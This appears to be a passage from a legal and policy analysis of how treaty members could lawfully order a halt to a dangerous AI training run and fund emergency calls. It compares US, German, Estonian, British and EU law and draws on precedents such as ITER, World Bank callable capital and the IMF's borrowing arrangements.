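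Existing statutes are poorly suited to ordering a halt in training. The President can restrict exports of chips and models, but domestic training is not an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act concerns property in which foreigners have an interest, and after the tariff ruling of February 2026 a court would read its general words cautiously. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew, lets the President allocate materials and facilities to promote national defence. A government lawyer could argue that this includes moving chips from a dangerous run to other work. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things produced, and judges who expect clear authorization for drastic measures would probably not read it as allowing the President to stop production.

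With a suitable statute, the order could take effect quickly. The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires a hearing before the government deprives anyone of property, but courts make an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials immediately shut down a surface mine if it posed an immediate danger to the public. The owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to respond within five days. An AI statute could copy this procedure almost exactly, letting the Commerce Secretary order a pause at once and giving the company a hearing the following week.

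But a hearing limited to whether the board had really issued the order would help the company as little as the British courts could help Hani Youssef against the UN list. The company would want to see the test results and argue that they were wrong. An American official or judge would therefore need access to the board's evidence and the power to lift the domestic order. If they lifted it while the board maintained its finding, the United States would break the treaty.

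The company might also demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A thirty-day pause would very probably require no payment, especially if the company could use its chips for other work.

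Compensation is more likely if the government takes control of the chips or the model. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power of compulsory purchase to gather chips into monitored sites. A claim for compensation would seldom delay a pause, because the usual remedy is money paid later.

A free speech claim could be more disruptive, since a judge can suspend the order while considering the claim. Some American courts, including a federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), have treated computer code as protected speech. The company could argue that training a model is also a form of expression. The government's best answer is that the pause depends on what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and not on any opinion. That answer would be weaker if the trigger were a vague finding of "worrisome" behaviour.

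### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three bills that would give the government some of the power it lacks. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
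| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards, emergency halts and limits on growth in capabilities |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

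SAFE AI could accommodate an international trigger most easily. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and what goes into developing a model, so the sponsors clearly want the law to cover work done before release.

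Congress could link this power to the project by adding a section that requires the Secretary to issue a thirty-day order when the safety board reports that a model has crossed a limit in the treaty, unless the Secretary finds that the evidence does not support the report. This would resemble the older statutes that took effect when a President found that a foreign event had occurred, and an American official would still review the board's report before an order reached the company. Removing the Secretary's discretion would make a breach of the treaty less likely, but it would strengthen the objection that a foreign body was making American law.

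Under MONITOR, Congress could make obedience to halt orders a condition of approval, and a company that had accepted the condition would find it harder to complain later. But the bill requires approval before release, which is too late to stop a training run. FRONTIER would need the most change. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold matches the imaginary project, but it is a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. If the United States joined MIRI's agreement with only that definition in its law, it would be obliged to halt many runs that the statute did not cover.

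The United States could also give its courts the power to order a halt. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had circulated in Congress. A judge in Washington could forbid the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise the draft. Under such a law, the board's finding would be one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. A model still in training might pose no imminent threat, even if it had failed every test in the treaty.

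None of these proposals is law. The original FRONTIER Act had Republican support when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), but he has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

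The executive is already acting without a statute. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as the Trump administration's current approach, which MONITOR would in effect formalize. A call from the White House might therefore stop a training run on Friday night. But the treaty partners would be relying on the company's cooperation and the President's goodwill, and a company that refused would have a good chance of winning in court.

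### A private company in Germany

The German government would also need a statute, and the Bundestag could not leave the main decisions to a ministry or the board. The Constitutional Court has long held that parliament must settle matters essential to the exercise of basic rights. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the court applied this rule to the choice to allow nuclear energy. It still accepted a statute that required safety precautions according to the current "state of science and technology", because a fixed standard would soon have been out of date.

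Following that precedent, the Bundestag could decide which kinds of training run the government may stop, for what dangers and for how long, and the ministry could update the technical limits by ordinance as the board revised them. Article 80 of the Basic Law lets parliament give such powers to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments, but does not mention foreign experts. It would therefore be safer for the ministry to adopt each new limit than for the statute to make the board's limits binding automatically. Adopting a limit would take perhaps a day or two if the ministry was ready.

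A company could object that the pause violated its occupational freedom under Article 12. The Court's test, which goes back to a 1958 case about pharmacies, is stricter for rules that keep people out of an occupation than for rules on how they practise it. A thirty-day pause in one training run is a rule on practice, and preventing serious harm should justify it. A long ban on all large runs would nearly shut a company that did nothing else out of its occupation, so the government would have to show a serious danger to a very important public interest. It could probably do so if the board's evidence was strong.

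Article 14 protects property, and the closest precedent is the Constitutional Court's 2016 ruling on Germany's exit from nuclear power. The court held that closing reactors early was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them. But the legislature still had to compensate the owners for some investments they had made relying on an earlier law that extended the reactors' lives. An AI company that had built a data centre after the government encouraged it to might make a similar claim, though a short pause would hardly support one.

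The nuclear exit also included a quick halt. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the federal and state governments agreed to shut the oldest reactors for three months, and the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut its Biblis plant. Two years later a court held that the order was unlawful, partly because the ministry had not heard the company first. RWE then sued for damages. A statute allowed the officials to stop a dangerous reactor, but they had acted on a political agreement without properly establishing that Biblis was dangerous. A ministry that simply forwarded the safety board's order would make a similar mistake.

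In Germany, a company's challenge to an administrative order also normally suspends the order until the court has decided. For a halt order to bind on Friday night even if the company challenges it, either the statute must provide that a challenge does not suspend it, or the ministry must order immediate enforcement and explain why. The company could still ask a court to restore the suspension, and the judges might decide within days.

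### European law, Estonia and Britain

Germany and Estonia also have to consider the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises the companies that provide such models. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a new model's first training run. Germany probably remains free to legislate on such runs.

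The treaty may be a bigger problem than the statute. Only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. If the board could also halt new training of a model already on the market, its orders would overlap with the Commission's powers. Germany and Estonia might then need the Union to join the treaty with them. A company could raise the point in court, and the Commission could sue both governments. The members could reduce the risk by limiting the board's orders to models not yet on the market, or by relying on national security, which the Act leaves to the states.

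In Estonia a ratified treaty takes precedence over conflicting statutes, but the board's order would still be addressed to the government, and officials may act against a company only on the basis of law. The constitution protects enterprise and property, and a court would probably ask whether the pause was proportionate, as the Supreme Court did with the bailout fund. Estonia's difficulty may be more practical, because an Estonian company might rent its computers in Texas. Two members would then have a duty to stop the same run and each might wait for the other, so the treaty should specify which of them acts.

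Britain has the fastest general power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations within hours if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and the existing law is too slow or uncertain. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after thirty days, though ministers can make new ones. A minister could use this power on Friday night to halt training of a model that someone was already using to prepare an attack. It would be harder to use for a model that had only exceeded a threshold score on a test, because the Act requires a threatened emergency and does not mention treaty obligations.

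A dedicated statute would be more reliable. After *Ahmed*, the asset-freezing case, ministers could not depend on a general power to do whatever seemed "necessary or expedient" for the project. Parliament would have to say expressly that ministers could stop a private company's work on the board's finding. The company could ask the High Court for an urgent order against the minister, and the judge would weigh the company's losses against the danger of letting training continue.

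### Whether stopping is easier than sending soldiers or money

It seems natural that a constitution would make it easier to halt a training run than to send soldiers or pay for a bailout, because a pause endangers no soldiers, needs no budget vote, and can be reversed by restarting the run. In Germany the difference is large. The Bundestag could probably not give general consent to unspecified military missions, but it could pass a law giving a minister standing power to halt dangerous training runs. It has passed similar laws for dangerous reactors and fuel shortages.

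This argument is convincing for the project's own run and mostly convincing for laboratories that a government controls, but less so for companies. Soldiers and tax money already belong to the state, so the constitutional dispute is about which state bodies may commit them. A company's computers are private property, and its owners can go to court in their own name. German and American judges rarely stop a troop deployment in time to matter, but a judge could lift a halt order against a company within a week. A pause in private training is therefore easier to authorize in advance than a troop deployment, but harder to keep in force once someone objects.

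A more fundamental objection is that a halt may have large and irreversible effects. If a rival outside the project kept training during a pause of several months, the members could permanently lose a military or economic lead. If the danger was real, ending the pause too early could be worse. A decision of that size seems like one that parliament should make itself, even though it involves no troops and little money. Like a limited military action, a pause can also grow into something larger if the board or council keeps extending it.

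The objection is strong against the clauses in the two draft treaties, which would let an international body keep a run stopped until the body was satisfied. It is much weaker against a thirty-day pause, after which the members could still change course. A fixed period would limit a halt much as the ceiling limits a member's payments to the bailout fund. In the four-member project, the council can extend the pause with three votes, so Estonia or the United States could be bound for a year by decisions it had opposed. A national statute could let the minister enforce the first thirty days of a pause and perhaps one extension, but require a parliamentary vote for anything longer. If parliament refused, the member would risk breaking the treaty, unless the treaty made longer pauses depend on that vote. But by then parliament would have had two months to examine the evidence.

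## A call for more money in a joint AI project

A long pause in training is expensive because the project has to keep paying its staff and guarding the unfinished model, and it may need to move the model to a more secure site or hire outsiders to test it. The treaty could let the safety board call on the members for that money. Whether they would pay in time depends mostly on their budget laws, and the American ones are the hardest to satisfy.

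### Money that only Congress can provide

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a statute that lets agencies take on and pay obligations for a stated purpose. Congress usually authorizes a programme in a separate statute, which provides no money. On the prevailing view, a treaty cannot provide money either, because the House does not vote on treaties.

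The Antideficiency Act bars officials from promising money first and asking Congress for it later. Under *31 U.S.C. § 1341*, they may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, or commit the government to pay before an appropriation exists, "unless authorized by law". GAO's *Antideficiency Act Background* compares an appropriation to money in the bank, which must cover the full cost of a promise even if payment comes later. The GAO decision *B-317450, Antideficiency Act* (2009) explains that an agency that breaks the rule must immediately report the violation to the President and Congress. The official responsible can lose pay or be fired, and the Act also carries criminal penalties.

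The words "unless authorized by law" allow Congress to grant contract authority, which, according to the training slides *Federal Appropriations Law*, lets an agency commit money, but not pay it out, before an appropriation. With contract authority, the Energy Secretary could sign a binding promise to fund the AI project, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the project received any.

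American negotiators often try to write this limit into the treaty. The agreement on the International Space Station, which JAXA's *Article 15 Funding* reproduces, makes each partner's financial obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds". The partners promise to make their best efforts to obtain the money, and must notify and consult one another if they have funding problems. If a President asks Congress for the funds in good faith and Congress refuses, the United States has not broken the agreement, but the other partners have to plan for the possibility that the American share will not arrive.

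### ITER in fiscal year 2008

The United States is building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, with Euratom (the European atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. ITER is probably the closest existing parallel to a joint AI project, because its members share the cost of one large research machine.

The Bush administration requested $160.0 million for the American contribution to the ITER fusion project in fiscal year 2008. According to *ITER* (2008), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, the House and Senate bills had both included the full fusion budget. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement entered into force, the final spending law provided nothing for the contribution and $10.724 million for related research. Appropriators also barred the Energy Department from moving money out of other fusion work to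 restore the contribution. The department called the result disappointing, and in January it told the ITER Organization that it still intended to meet its obligations but would have to defer that year's cash payment.

The articles of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) do not contain the availability phrase, so the United States had promised its contribution without that protection, but Congress still withheld the money. The other members could do little, because the agreement provides for consultation and mediation but allows arbitration only if the parties to a dispute agree to it.

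Senator Lamar Alexander called the cut an "embarrassing mistake" and warned that it might cost the United States $750 million under a default clause (AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008)). The agreement's articles don't mention that sum, but they bar members from withdrawing for ten years and require a departing member to contribute its share of the construction cost. Alexander may have had these terms in mind. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice replied that she hoped Congress would fund the project fully. In February 2009 congressional negotiators agreed on $124 million for the following fiscal year, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

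ITER could tolerate the delay because its members expected to spend many years building it, but a safety board that needs guards and testers within a month could not wait for the next budget.

### Callable capital at the World Bank

Congress has made some promises that are meant to hold despite its yearly budget disputes. The United States has subscribed to $49.2 billion of callable capital in the World Bank's main lending arm. According to the World Bank's *IBRD Callable Capital* (2024), Congress has appropriated only $7.66 billion of this, all of it before 1981. Since then Congress has normally passed "program limitations", which let the Treasury subscribe up to a stated amount but provide no cash. The Treasury still regards the whole subscription as a binding commitment, backed by the full faith and credit of the United States, as its bonds are.

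The Bank's Executive Directors can call the capital by a majority of the total voting power, and only to meet the Bank's obligations on its bonds and guarantees. The United States holds about a sixth of the shares, so it could not block a call. It could pay its first $7.66 billion within days, once the White House budget office had released the money. The Treasury would have to ask Congress to appropriate the other $41.5 billion or so. The Treasury could send that request within a few days, but it gives no estimate of how long Congress would take.

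Other members have similar gaps. The World Bank calculates that governments could pay at least $65 billion of the $296 billion total without another parliamentary vote. That is rather optimistic, because it includes the whole callable capital of Japan, Germany and France, about $48 billion, and these countries can pay without a vote only if the payment fits within their existing budgets. The five countries that have appropriated money or given standing authority account for about $17 billion. *Backstopping multilateral development banks*, from the London think tank ODI, puts the amount available within a month at over $60 billion and argues that this is far more than most realistic calls would require.

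The gaps matter less to the Bank than they would to an AI project. No development bank has ever called its capital. The World Bank would also have warning, since a call would follow a long series of missed repayments and credit downgrades, and it may call the capital well before its own debts fall due. The safety board might have no such warning and learn of its emergency from a single test result.

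### The IMF's standing credit lines

The International Monetary Fund has a faster arrangement. It lends mainly from quotas, the sums its members subscribe. When these run short, it can borrow from about forty countries and central banks under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB). Each participant promises to lend up to a fixed amount.

The IMF's *New Arrangements to Borrow* sets out three steps for activating its credit lines. First, the Managing Director proposes activation because the IMF needs more money to prevent or deal with a crisis in the world's monetary system. Second, if the participants are not unanimous, they vote, and those in favour must hold 85% of the credit lines eligible to vote. Finally, the Executive Board must approve. An activation lasts at most six months and has a maximum amount. During that time, the Managing Director can call on participants under plans that the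 Board has approved, and they must transfer the money promptly. The IMF does not call on countries whose own finances have become too weak, and it repays what it borrows within ten years, with interest.

A participant with more than 15% of the eligible credit lines can therefore block activation alone. The United States held about 20% in 2009, according to the U.S. Code. Its share has since fallen but appears to remain slightly above 15%, so it can probably still block activation.

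The veto matters because Congress has attached its own conditions to the American credit line. Before activation, the Treasury Secretary must report on whether the IMF needs the money and has fully explored other sources. The Secretary must also certify that the IMF's lending capacity, not counting borrowed money, is likely to fall below 100 billion special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), and that activation is in the strategic economic interest of the United States. If the Secretary cannot certify this, the United States can veto activation, so that the international duty to lend does not arise before the domestic conditions are met. If the American share fell below 15%, the other participants could activate the credit lines anyway, and the United States would owe a loan that its own law did not allow it to make.

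A change in quotas is slower because it needs a new American statute. The IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in December 2023 (IMF's *Renewal of the NAB*). It cannot take effect without American consent, and the Executive Board extended the deadline for consent again in November 2025 (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025)). In April 2026 the Managing Director still hoped Congress would approve the increase that year (Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026)). The IMF then gave members until November to consent (Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

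### German commitment authorizations

A German budget normally covers one year, but it can contain commitment authorizations (*Verpflichtungsermächtigungen*), which let a ministry make promises that will cost money in later years. The budget sets a total for these promises and normally divides it by year. For example, the budget for 2027 might let the research ministry promise an AI project €300 million for 2028 and €200 million for 2029. The ministry has to make the promise while the authorization is valid, usually by the end of 2027.

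The Bundestag still includes the money in the 2028 and 2029 budgets, but Germany already owes it by then, and leaving it out would not cancel the debt. If parliament has not passed a budget when the year begins, Article 111 of the Basic Law lets the government make the payments needed to meet the state's legal obligations. In the United States, contract authority also lets the government commit to spending before Congress provides the money, but officials cannot pay if Congress never provides it.

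Commitment authorizations work well for instalments with known dates but are less suitable for callable capital, since nobody knows whether or when it will have to be paid. Article 115 therefore has a separate rule for guarantees that may lead to spending in later years. These guarantees need a federal law that states the amount or makes it possible to calculate. Germany treats its callable capital at the World Bank as a guarantee of this kind.

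### A promise of €20 billion

Suppose the treaty for the four-member project includes €20 billion of callable capital. The safety board may call €5 billion of this if it finds the project cannot keep a dangerous model secure with the money it has. Members must pay within 30 days and then restore the promised total to €20 billion so that the board can call again.

| Member | Share | Total promise | Due in 30 days | Likely time to pay under ordinary rules |
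|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | €10 billion | €2.5 billion | Unpredictable without an appropriation |
| Germany | 25% | €5 billion | €1.25 billion | Up to two months |
| Britain | 24% | €4.8 billion | €1.2 billion | Two to three months, perhaps less |
| Estonia | 1% | €200 million | €50 million | Perhaps a month |

The estimates for Germany and Britain come from what they told the World Bank about a call for money there. Germany would take about a month to check the demand. If the payment exceeded the money already budgeted for guarantees by €50 million or more, the finance ministry would also have to notify the Bundestag's budget committee, which could take another month. Britain has not approved any payments in advance, and the House of Commons would have to pass an order each time. Estonia did not describe its procedure. Nearby Lithuania expects to pay within a month if its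 finance ministry has the money, but says it could take several months if parliament has to act.

If the members treated the board's call like one from the World Bank, the project might have €50 million of its €5 billion on the thirtieth day.

Special legislation could greatly improve this. Britain's Parliament could charge the payments directly to the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so that they need no further vote. It did this in 1972 for British contributions to the European Communities. The Bundestag could budget for likely calls, as it must for the euro bailout fund. Estonia could keep €50 million in reserve. These three members would then supply €2.5 billion on time.

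The other half would depend on whether Congress had appropriated the money in advance, and on how it had worded the appropriation. The treaty sets the promise in euros, and at $1.10 to the euro the American share of one call is $2.75 billion. If Congress appropriated exactly that amount and the dollar then weakened to $1.20, the share would rise to $3 billion, and the Antideficiency Act would stop officials from paying the last $250 million. Congress avoided this problem with the NAB by authorizing the "dollar equivalent" of an amount in special drawing rights. It should also make the money available until spent, because an appropriation for a single year might expire before the board needed it.

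The treaty could make the other members cover a missing American payment, as the bailout fund's treaty does when a member fails to pay. Germany would then owe €2.5 billion for the first call, Britain €2.4 billion and Estonia €100 million. Their parliaments might well refuse to insure the project against a decision by Congress not to pay.

The promise may also be unconstitutional in Germany. It has no upper limit, because Germany must restore the capital. Two calls a year for five years would cost Germany €12.5 billion on a nominal promise of €5 billion. Germany has no vote on a call, so its parliament cannot influence the payment, and the trigger, "cannot keep a dangerous model secure", is loose. Together, these defects fail the German court's budget test. Estonia's court accepted a payment that Estonia could not veto, but it relied on the payment having a fixed maximum.

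### Four changes to the promise

The members could set a ceiling by deleting the duty to restore the capital and providing that no member ever pays more than its share of €20 billion, even if another defaults. This would probably satisfy the German and Estonian courts, since Germany would pay at most €5 billion, about 1% of its yearly federal budget, and Estonia at most €200 million, about half a percent of its annual output. The ceiling would not slow down a call, but after four full calls the board could not raise any more money, however serious the next emergency was. If the United States never paid and the other members had to cover its share, Germany, Britain and Estonia would reach their ceilings after two calls, and the project would have raised €10 billion.

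The members could pay the first €5 billion into a separate account when the treaty takes effect. The board could then spend it the day it decided to, and no later Congress could take it back. This is the most reliable design but the hardest to get through a legislature. Congress would have to find $2.75 billion at once, in competition with everything else in the budget, for an emergency that might never happen. If the members borrowed the money at 3%, it would cost them €150 million a year, less any interest the account earned. After the first call, the members would need new votes to refill the account.

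Congress could instead appropriate the money but keep it in the Treasury until the board called for it, as it did with World Bank capital before 1981. Payment would take a few days longer, and Congress could cancel the appropriation before the money was paid. American budgets assigned no cost to those older appropriations because a call seemed so unlikely. Congress's budget experts could hardly consider a call that unlikely from a board created to respond to dangerous models. Denmark more realistically charges the expected loss on new guarantees to its budget. If Germany did this and put the chance of a call at 10%, its €1.25 billion share would appear as a cost of €125 million.

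The treaty could require the council to approve each call by an 85% majority, with votes in proportion to contributions, as in the IMF's New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB). The United States, Germany and Britain could each block a call, while Estonia could not. The Bundestag could instruct the German representative, which would answer the constitutional objection more directly than a ceiling does. The vote might take one or two weeks of the 30 days, and more if a parliament was in recess. A bigger drawback than the delay is that a government that wanted training to resume, or simply to save money, could block the call and leave the project unable to secure its model. The members could reduce the delay by letting a call stand unless a member with a blocking share objected within seven days. Even if the United States voted in favour, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

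The promise could expire after five years unless every member renewed it. The American authority to lend under the NAB has a similar limit and currently ends on 31 December 2030. An expiry date would not slow a call made during the five years, and it would give each new parliament a chance to reconsider. But as the date approached, any member could demand concessions for renewing, and the project could not count on the money for a training run that would finish afterwards. The delay over IMF quotas suggests that members should begin renewal at least two or three years early. The treaty should also provide that a call made before the expiry date remains payable after it.

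These changes work better in combination. The members could pay €5 billion into the account for the board to use on its own authority, and promise the other €15 billion subject to an 85% vote, a firm ceiling and a five-year limit. Parliaments would then have already spent the money that the board could use quickly, and would keep some influence over the rest. If Congress still refused to appropriate its €7.5 billion share of the later money in advance, the treaty should make that share subject to the availability of appropriated funds, and the project should plan for emergencies on the assumption that it will have €12.5 billion.
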